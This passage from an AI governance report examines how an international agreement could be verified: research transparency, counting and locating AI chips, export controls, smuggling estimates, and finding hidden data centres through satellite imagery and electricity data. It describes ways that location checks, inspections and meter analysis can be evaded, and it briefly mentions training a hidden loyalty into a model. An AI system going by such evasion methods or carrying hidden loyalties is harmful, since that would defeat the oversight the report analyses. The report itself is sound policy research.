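The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, has suggested a far more radical remedy called total research transparency. It is part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The models' weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

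Someone who helped run METR's four-company study explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence why an evaluator would want this. METR had to choose its questions in advance and show that each was obviously connected to the risk. It couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the blogger compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

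Confidentiality also kept METR from properly analyzing the answers it did get. For months only a few staff could see everything that went into the study, and when they could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised considerations the team had missed. During METR's first exercise inside a company, one employee had to hide its progress from his manager for three weeks.

Open research would let outsiders find problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at rival companies, who know how developers can cut corners, could check one another's work. Enforcement would be easier too, because anyone could check whether a training run followed the rules. A company would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a model that governments rely on.

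The objections are serious, and the post accepts the main ones. Companies would lose trade secrets worth enormous sums, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Under the plan, however, the agreement would bind both countries, so neither could use the other's discoveries to race ahead.

That answer works only if there are no secret projects. A covert programme could read everyone else's research and contribute nothing. Better algorithms also let a project use fewer chips, so publishing them would help the groups that are hardest to find. And if anyone could run experiments on a leading model, somebody would have to stop people from training it to do harm, even if they never obtained the weights. Transparency on this scale therefore makes most sense after a monitor has brought the chips under control, and would be reckless before then.

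The post predicts that a weaker measure will have to suffice, namely audits by outsiders who work inside the companies. Another possibility is to show officials the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full assessment whether or not the company agreed. If nothing leaked, this would answer most of the objection about trade secrets, but the evidence would still be hard to understand. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

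## Counting and tracking AI chips

An authority that wants to know who could be training a powerful model can start with a short list of factories. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips and does most of the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to the building where it is installed. They also think a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today.

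Chips become harder to track once they go on sale. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server builders such as Supermicro and Dell, and through a few large distributors who in turn supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), explains that under American law Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

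Most experience with tracking chips comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Smuggling shows how well a government can track chips when somebody is trying to hide them. A smuggled chip isn't evidence of an unsafe project, though, since its new owner may be running an ordinary chatbot.

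### A stock check of the world's chips

Accounting for AI chips involves working out how many have been made, how many each company has bought, and how many are left over. Outsiders don't have the factories' records, so Epoch AI estimates production from the chip sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. To identify the owners, it uses Nvidia's earnings statements and analysts' estimates, which suggest that five American companies provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025. It divides that half among the five using further estimates and their capital spending. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of the company's data centres, and China's from the revenue Nvidia reports there.

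Koopmanschap and Barten used this account to calculate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips could be traced to the companies that own them. The table's first two rows divide the 15.7 million using Epoch AI's estimate that the five largest owners hold 71% of the total.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 14.3 | 71% |
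| Other named companies, such as xAI | About 1.4 | 7% |
| Chinese customers, not counting smuggled chips | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but they are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total must be about 20 million H100-equivalents. An older Nvidia A100 counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent and a newer B200 as about 2.5, so a missing million H100-equivalents could be just 400,000 B200s.

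"Traced" is also too strong a word, because Epoch AI divided up sales rather than following individual chips, and some of its estimates are very uncertain. It estimates that the chips Google designs for itself amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range spans 1.4 million, which is 70 times the 20,000 H100s that Parshall estimates a two-year training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. The 3.36 million in the last row are not all hidden, since many belong to smaller companies that Epoch AI did not list separately. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more research would reduce the unexplained remainder to about a million. Such estimates can show which companies dominate AI, but a secret project's chips could easily fit within the margin of error.

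A register of serial numbers would be much more precise. The factory would enter each chip, each buyer would report receiving it, and the last owner would report when it broke. Because some chips do fail, an owner could still hide a few working ones by reporting them broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would write off about 450 a year. An owner that wrote off 5,000 would attract attention, but nobody would notice if 16 of the 450 were still working somewhere else.

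Comparing purchases with stock has raised suspicions about one company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia's records of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap gives an investigator a good reason to ask where the other 50,000 or so are, though it doesn't prove that they went to China.

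### How many chips smugglers took to China

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. By then, prosecutors had charged three men affiliated with Supermicro over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, had also used Chinese government records and trade data to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

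Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate trade. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of these. Epoch AI lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

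The second method starts with the black market inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and some talk to journalists. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (normally between about 200 and 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
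|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate trade | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggled chips investigators detect. If all 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detected 80% of smuggled chips, the true total would be 375,000. At a detection rate of 10%, it would be 3 million, and at Epoch AI's middle guess of 25%, it would be 1.2 million. The first method gives less than half of that last figure because Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations. For instance, it assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Epoch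 AI gives the upper limit of the detection rate as 80% in its main text but 60% in a footnote.

Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at about 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It argues that chip smugglers are easier to detect than drug smugglers because the records of one deal reveal earlier ones. That is plausible, but investigators have usually found those records too late to stop the smuggling.

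The combined range is narrower than either of the other two because Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods, which cancels some of their errors. Errors would not cancel if both methods relied on the same mistaken reports, and some of the same chips do appear in both. Two earlier studies reached similar results. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

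Even at the low end of the range, smugglers got hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents past a government that was looking for them. The chips did not all go to one place. One Chinese dealer described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough to modify a powerful model but far too few to train a leading one. A state that wanted 20,000 chips would have to buy from many such dealers or find a supplier on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case.

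### Timing a signal

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. But a device in the packaging can't track the server once someone has unpacked it. Location verification by signal delay would let officials check where the chip itself is for as long as it is in use.

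Each advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it and can be used to check roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip uses its key to produce a reply that no other chip could produce, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km. It will usually be much closer, because cables don't run straight and the equipment at each end takes time to respond.

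A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or a nearby one on a congested network. Whether a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China depends on how far away the server is. Singapore is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Bangkok is only about 800 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within 8 milliseconds to rule out China, unless a second server narrowed down the chip's location.

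The method gives only a rough location, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges it precise enough for export controls and harder to fake than GPS. It is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software for the chips would cost under $1 million to develop, and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have made a basic version work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own.

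Location checks that rely on network timing can be evaded. Someone who controls the network connection or a landmark server can falsify the timing, and someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

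The check also works only if the chip is switched on and connected, so it can't find one stored in a warehouse or being shipped. The operators of a covert data centre would also have good reason to keep their chips offline. A missing reply therefore has to count as a warning, which requires a register of the chips that should reply and their last known owners. Investigators could then visit those owners, but they still wouldn't know where the chips had gone.

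### Inspections and recalls

Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of locating exported chips. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four conditions. The table compares their conclusions with the ratings Avellar and Grunewald gave similar methods.

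| Method | What the owner has to do | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Keep chips connected | High | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Let inspectors in to check serial numbers | High | Yes |
| Random recall | Send chosen chips to an embassy or similar office within a day or two | High | No |
| Video inspection | Show the equipment on camera | Medium | No |

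Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about recalls, in which an official asks an owner to send in randomly chosen chips. A small sample can reveal that many chips are missing. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips, an official who recalls 30 has a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the owner has sold only 1%, the official needs to recall about 300 for a similar chance. But CSET does not consider the method secure enough, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with a false label. Recalls therefore work only if the staff who receive the chips can recognise fakes.

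Inspectors can be fooled as well. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of the company's representatives with those the company submitted before the visit, test that the machines run, and check the labels for signs of tampering.

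The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Because this was a simulation, the result depends on how well the researchers anticipated smugglers' behaviour. They also think signal delay has serious limitations and recommend inspections as a supplement, especially when there is reason for suspicion. BIS could not inspect everyone with its small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking.

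### Who is renting the chips

Confirming that a chip is where its owner said it would be doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers in the region or an intermediary with ties to China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in other countries without breaking American export rules. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this rented compute.

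On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to close this gap, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such companies had until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts sales to American companies there.

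"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in a little under 14 months. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, but a customer could apparently stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected sites. The rule also doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters.

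To obey it, a cloud company has to know who its customers are. Banks do similar checks, called "know your customer", to prevent money laundering. A basic check confirms that the customer is a real company, while an enhanced one traces its owners through corporate records to find out whether it is a front. Avellar and Grunewald think enhanced checks are a good screen before a sale but can't show what a customer does afterwards. They also suggest checking whether a customer's declared purpose fits its business, and having auditors examine how much compute a cloud company has supplied to each customer.

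Cloud companies already measure usage to bill customers, so it would cost them little more to report every customer with more than a few hundred chips to an authority. This would reveal a start-up that had quietly begun a large training run. But a covert state programme could avoid detection by renting through front companies or using its own hardware, and a small group with 16 chips would look like any other small customer. Companies like OpenAI are already known to be large customers, so it would be more useful to know what they are computing, which checking their identity wouldn't reveal.

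### Nvidia's new requirement and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is a small fraction of the millions in use. The requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed, but not American companies or any universities, which are one of the routes Kondi identified. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it would be looking for reasons to stop selling to its own customers.

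The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would give tracking AI chips a legal basis. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that is exported or changes owners abroad. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be signal delay or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, and that a year is a long time at the current pace of AI. The quoted text also seems to leave out chips already installed abroad, unless they change owners or move to another country.

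Lawmakers have been trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add three chip bills, including this one, and his was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another of the three would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package by 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that one of its sponsors was urging the Senate to act.

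### Objections from industry and abroad

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was feasible. Foster sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, but his account is easier to believe because Nvidia later decided to impose tracking on some customers. The larger burden may fall on honest buyers. An American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that people who had already passed its background checks now faced a new layer of compliance.

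The security objection is harder to dismiss. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that compulsory tracking would create an "attack surface", an extra way for hackers to get in. A flaw in the tracking software would affect every chip that carried it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal the model, the data or the calculations. It also points out that chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as power use and temperature. This reply addresses privacy better than it addresses software flaws. Independent experts would need to test the software for flaws before companies installed it on millions of chips.

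Foreign governments may not want their data centres to report to an American company. Schneier (2025) notes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. Replying to a timing signal is very different from shutting down on command, but a buyer can't easily tell which functions a chip contains. If governments distrust American chips, their companies have another reason to buy Chinese ones, which no American agency would track.

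### Chips made in China

This is already the main limit on tracking in China. By the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute there, measured by the chips' advertised speed and excluding smuggled hardware. The United States has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that these sales do not seem to have slowed China's effort to replace American chips with its own. Huawei's chips don't run Nvidia's software, and American inspectors can't enter a Chinese data centre without the government's permission.

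Better enforcement of export controls would reduce China's total compute, but it could hardly stop a covert state programme. Chinese customers legally own about 1.12 million H100-equivalents, and the government could take 20,000 of these, less than 2%, from its own companies without smuggling any. The American government could do the same even more easily, since the five largest owners are all American and the new rules are designed to restrict foreigners. A country that tracks chips for its own purposes won't use the results to expose its secret programme.

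Each government would therefore need a way to check the other's chips, with inspectors at factories in both countries and a register that both could trust. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the governments would verify each other's work. Even if the governments agreed on a method, the register would cover only new chips and older chips that owners chose to declare, so inspectors would have to find the rest by searching for the buildings that house them.

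## Finding undeclared data centres

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so anyone who runs a lot of chips has to bring power into a building and remove the heat. A large data centre therefore has a substation, which lowers the voltage of the incoming supply, and rows of cooling machines outdoors. A satellite could photograph it while it is being built. A small data centre may need only a bigger air conditioner, and the clearest sign of one may be that it uses as much electricity at night as during the day.

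### Identifying sites from satellite images

Epoch AI keeps a public list of the largest AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. Its analysts usually start with news reports, company announcements and permits, and then look for the site in overhead images. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because Amazon had put up similar ones in Indiana. They also find some data centres by chance, as when they were looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

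Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. They count the units, measure the fans and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove, which is close to the power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

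Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without the owner's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. But Huawei wasn't trying to hide the site, and outsiders already knew where to look.

Epoch AI now covers 96 data centres with a total of 15.1 GW of computing equipment. It estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That share isn't a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest recent sites and most owners of the others have no reason to hide them. Two of the gaps in its coverage would still matter in a search for a secret project. Sites below 100 MW attract less notice, and Amazon's standard data centres, each of which can hold tens of thousands of chips,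 have no obvious cooling fans outside.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites whose locations were already public. In April 2025 the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after the public complained.

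Satellite images are good for checking what a company says about a known site, but the Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding an unknown one. Many large buildings look alike, smaller data centres may occupy part of an existing building, and clouds can block the view. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering the land area of the United States once would cost about $140 million even at the lowest price. A government with its own satellites wouldn't have to pay this, but it would still have to examine the images.

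The best time to look for an undeclared data centre is during construction. Clearing the land, laying foundations and putting up a steel frame take months, and an image taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of computers will stand. A monitor who suspects a finished building can look for images taken while it was being built.

Heat can show whether a finished building is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations. The owner was mining bitcoin there. Training an AI model would also have produced a lot of heat, so an investigator can't tell from a thermal image what a data centre is being used for.

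### How small a site satellites can find

In 2025 Joshua Clymer built and tested a classifier to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites in the sample, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips depends on this one analysis. A national search would also depend on how many factories and warehouses the classifier wrongly flagged.

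The limit is roughly there because smaller sites need less conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a large array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower, so such an array would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use ordinary chillers instead. A site with 100 needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

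The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for different numbers of H100-equivalents. "Partly" means that a method may help but is unreliable.

| Method | Is the owner hiding the site? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly | Fails |
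| Aircraft and drones | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | No | Works | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Electricity records | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Documents and informants | No | Works | Works | Partly | Partly |

It is hard to judge from public information how well documents and informants reveal hidden sites, because that depends largely on what intelligence agencies can do. The other ratings for hidden sites are judgements, not test results, and Koopmanschap and Barten call them very uncertain. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult. A site with 10,000 could repeat GPT-4's training in about a month.

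Combining detection methods helps because they fail for different reasons. A building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors can help detect underground sites, but only if somebody already suspects a place and can put the sensors nearby.

### A site with its own electricity meter

Koopmanschap and Barten rate electricity records as useless for finding 100 chips, because the site would use about as much power as a mid-sized business. Parshall is more optimistic, even about sites with only 16 H100s, because a monitor can also check how steady the use is. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as about 20 American households. This would be obvious on a home's meter. A business could normally use that much, but most businesses use much less power at night, so their average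 use is only about half their peak, whereas a site that trains AI day and night has an average close to its peak.

Among 796 measured buildings that drew at least 50 kW on average, Parshall found only six whose average draw was above 90% of their peak in a typical month. A computer model of American commercial buildings contained almost none. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that can collect the necessary data, so a utility could look for such buildings without installing much new equipment.

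If the measured share of 0.8% held for all the roughly 490,000 commercial buildings that average at least 50 kW, the check would wrongly flag about 3,700 of them. Inspectors could visit them all in a year. But the true share may be higher, because most of the measured buildings belonged to universities and public bodies, and cold stores or telephone exchanges may use power more steadily. The sample also leaves out buildings that average less than 50 kW, which is nearly twice the load of a 16-chip site. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, so roughly half the buildings that such a site could resemble are too small to be in the sample. Parshall's conclusion that a monitor can almost always identify a site with its own meter is therefore better supported for 32 chips than for 16.

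With faster measurements, a monitor might recognise training itself. In each training step, the chips use more power while computing than while exchanging data, which creates a regular pulse in their power use. Parshall tested a detector by adding recordings of three real AI jobs, with pulses every 10 to 16 seconds, to electricity data from two research campuses. The detector found the pulse in every hour of data in some cases and hardly at all in others, depending on the wiring and how much other equipment shared the line. It also produced too many false alarms for national use. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from local substations to customers, and one false alarm a day on each would add up to six million a month.

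### A site behind a larger customer's meter

A small data centre can go unnoticed if it shares a meter with a large business. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a data centre using less than a fifth of its host's electricity. A host for 16 H100s would therefore have to use at least 128 kW on average, and about 235,000 American sites do. Electricity records can't show which of them has the chips, so inspectors would have to visit some at random.

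Parshall calculates that a project would need about 130 sites with 16 H100s each to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, or 298 if its hardware stayed within the draft treaty's memory limit. It is safer to plan for 130, because fewer sites are harder for inspectors to find.

If inspectors visit 5,400 of the 235,000 candidates, each hidden site has a 2.3% chance of being visited and a 97.7% chance of escaping. The chance that all 130 escape is 0.977^130, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Spread over two years, the work comes to 2,700 inspections a year, and the inspectors would have an even chance of finding the first site within about six months. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety in the United States, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

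Finishing sooner would not help the project hide much better. To train the same model in one year, it would need about twice as many sites, so inspectors making the same number of visits a year would have the same chance of finding one before training ended.

A larger training run needs more sites, which makes it easier to detect. The table below shows how many inspections are needed each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The last column assumes that inspectors don't know how large the hidden sites are, so they have to check possible hosts of every size.

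| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | If half the visits to a hidden site miss it | If the size of the sites is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,750 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

If the project used fewer, larger sites, it would have fewer places to put them. A single site with 2,048 chips could do the 10²⁶ FLOP run in two years. It would draw 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American sites use enough electricity to hide that, so inspectors could visit nearly all of them at a rate of about 330 a year. Small runs are the hardest to catch. Random inspection works poorly against a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under half of what GPT-4 took, and would be hopeless against a group with one server cupboard.

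The calculation also assumes that electricity records would expose any site using more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested this with a simple rule that flagged a meter if its monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The rule missed 17% to 26% of the simulated sites it should have caught. Inspectors would have to add those hosts to the candidates for random visits, which would roughly double the number of inspections. If half the visits to hidden sites also failed to detect them, the number of inspections for a 10²⁶ run would rise from 2,650 to about 10,000.

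The rule also flagged 17 of 804 meters when there was no hidden site. At that rate, it would raise about 26,000 false alarms among the roughly 1.22 million American accounts that average at least as much power as a 16-chip site. Inspecting all 26,000 would take far more work than the 2,650 random inspections. Better analysis could reduce both kinds of error, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

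More efficient hardware will make the search harder. Parshall estimates that recent Nvidia servers can provide 16 H100-equivalents for about 15 to 18 kW including cooling, instead of 26 kW. The electricity use of a building averaging only 75 kW could mask a 15 kW site, which would add many buildings to the list of possible hosts.

Finding one site wouldn't necessarily stop the project either, because the other 129 could carry on training while investigators traced the owner. But they could start with the captured machines, the electrician who connected them and the company that paid the host.

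### How BC Hydro found stolen electricity

BC Hydro, the main electricity company in British Columbia, Canada, has already searched for thousands of hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, indoor cannabis growers were stealing about 850 million kilowatt-hours a year from it, equal to 1.6% of its sales. Parshall estimates from police records that the lamps at each site drew 20 to 32 kW, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites. If fans and cooling used as much power as an American model suggests, each site drew more in total, and there were about 1,200 to 1,700 sites. BC Hydro had been catching only 430 to 594 thefts a year.

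The company gave its customers smart meters and analysed the readings for signs of theft. It later added an energy balance, which compares the electricity entering a feeder with the total on the customers' meters along it. Some power is always lost as heat in the wires, but an unusually large gap suggests that somebody is stealing electricity. By December 2015 BC Hydro had 9,116 measuring points for these comparisons, about six for each feeder, and most were devices already on its network. When the analysis pointed to a section of the grid, field staff went to find the source.

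BC Hydro credits its smart-meter programme with cutting electricity theft by more than 80%. Theft had been falling since 2012, several years before the company introduced energy balancing across feeders, so most of the early improvement came from the smart meters and from simpler analysis of meters and transformers.

This is encouraging evidence that a utility can find thousands of loads the size of a small AI site. But an energy balance finds only electricity that nobody pays for. If an AI project pays its bill, its electricity is counted both at the feeder and at the customer's meter, leaving no gap between the two. BC Hydro also had a reason to look, because it was losing about $100 million a year. A utility has no such reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, so a government would have to require the search.

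Utilities have found smaller loads too. Sacramento's utility sent police the addresses of homes that averaged as little as 3.8 kW, a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses. Privacy campaigners have challenged the practice in court. But finding homes that use too much electricity is little evidence that utilities could find a site on a commercial meter.

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining is a less encouraging precedent. In June 2021 Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 mining projects that the state grid company had identified. Cambridge University data showed almost no bitcoin mining in China that August, but 22.3% of the world's total in September, which the Cambridge researchers took as a sign of substantial underground mining. So even a government that controls the grid may not find every site quickly, although China had only just begun to look.

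### A state that hides its own project

The American study assumes that the authorities want to find the hidden sites and can trust the meters. It also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, which no utility meter would record. Large generators, like the turbines in Memphis, are visible from the air, but a monitor would have to know where to look, perhaps from fuel and equipment records. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make this look normal. Parshall also leaves out chips hidden inside declared data centres, on the assumption that inspectors would check those separately.

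A government hiding its own project could control the utility, the electricity records and the inspectors. It could also put all the chips in one large industrial complex, so it would have less need to scatter them. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites use at least 150 MW on average, enough to disguise the 32 MW that a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP would draw, and that about half of them generate their own power. The sites include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, which already have a lot of cooling equipment.

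If an agreement gave foreign inspectors the right to visit the fifty sites on the list, they could cover them all in a few months. The list would be longer in China, which has more heavy industry, and either government might refuse access to its military bases. The 2,700 random inspections would be even harder to arrange, because no government has yet agreed to let foreigners inspect thousands of its businesses.

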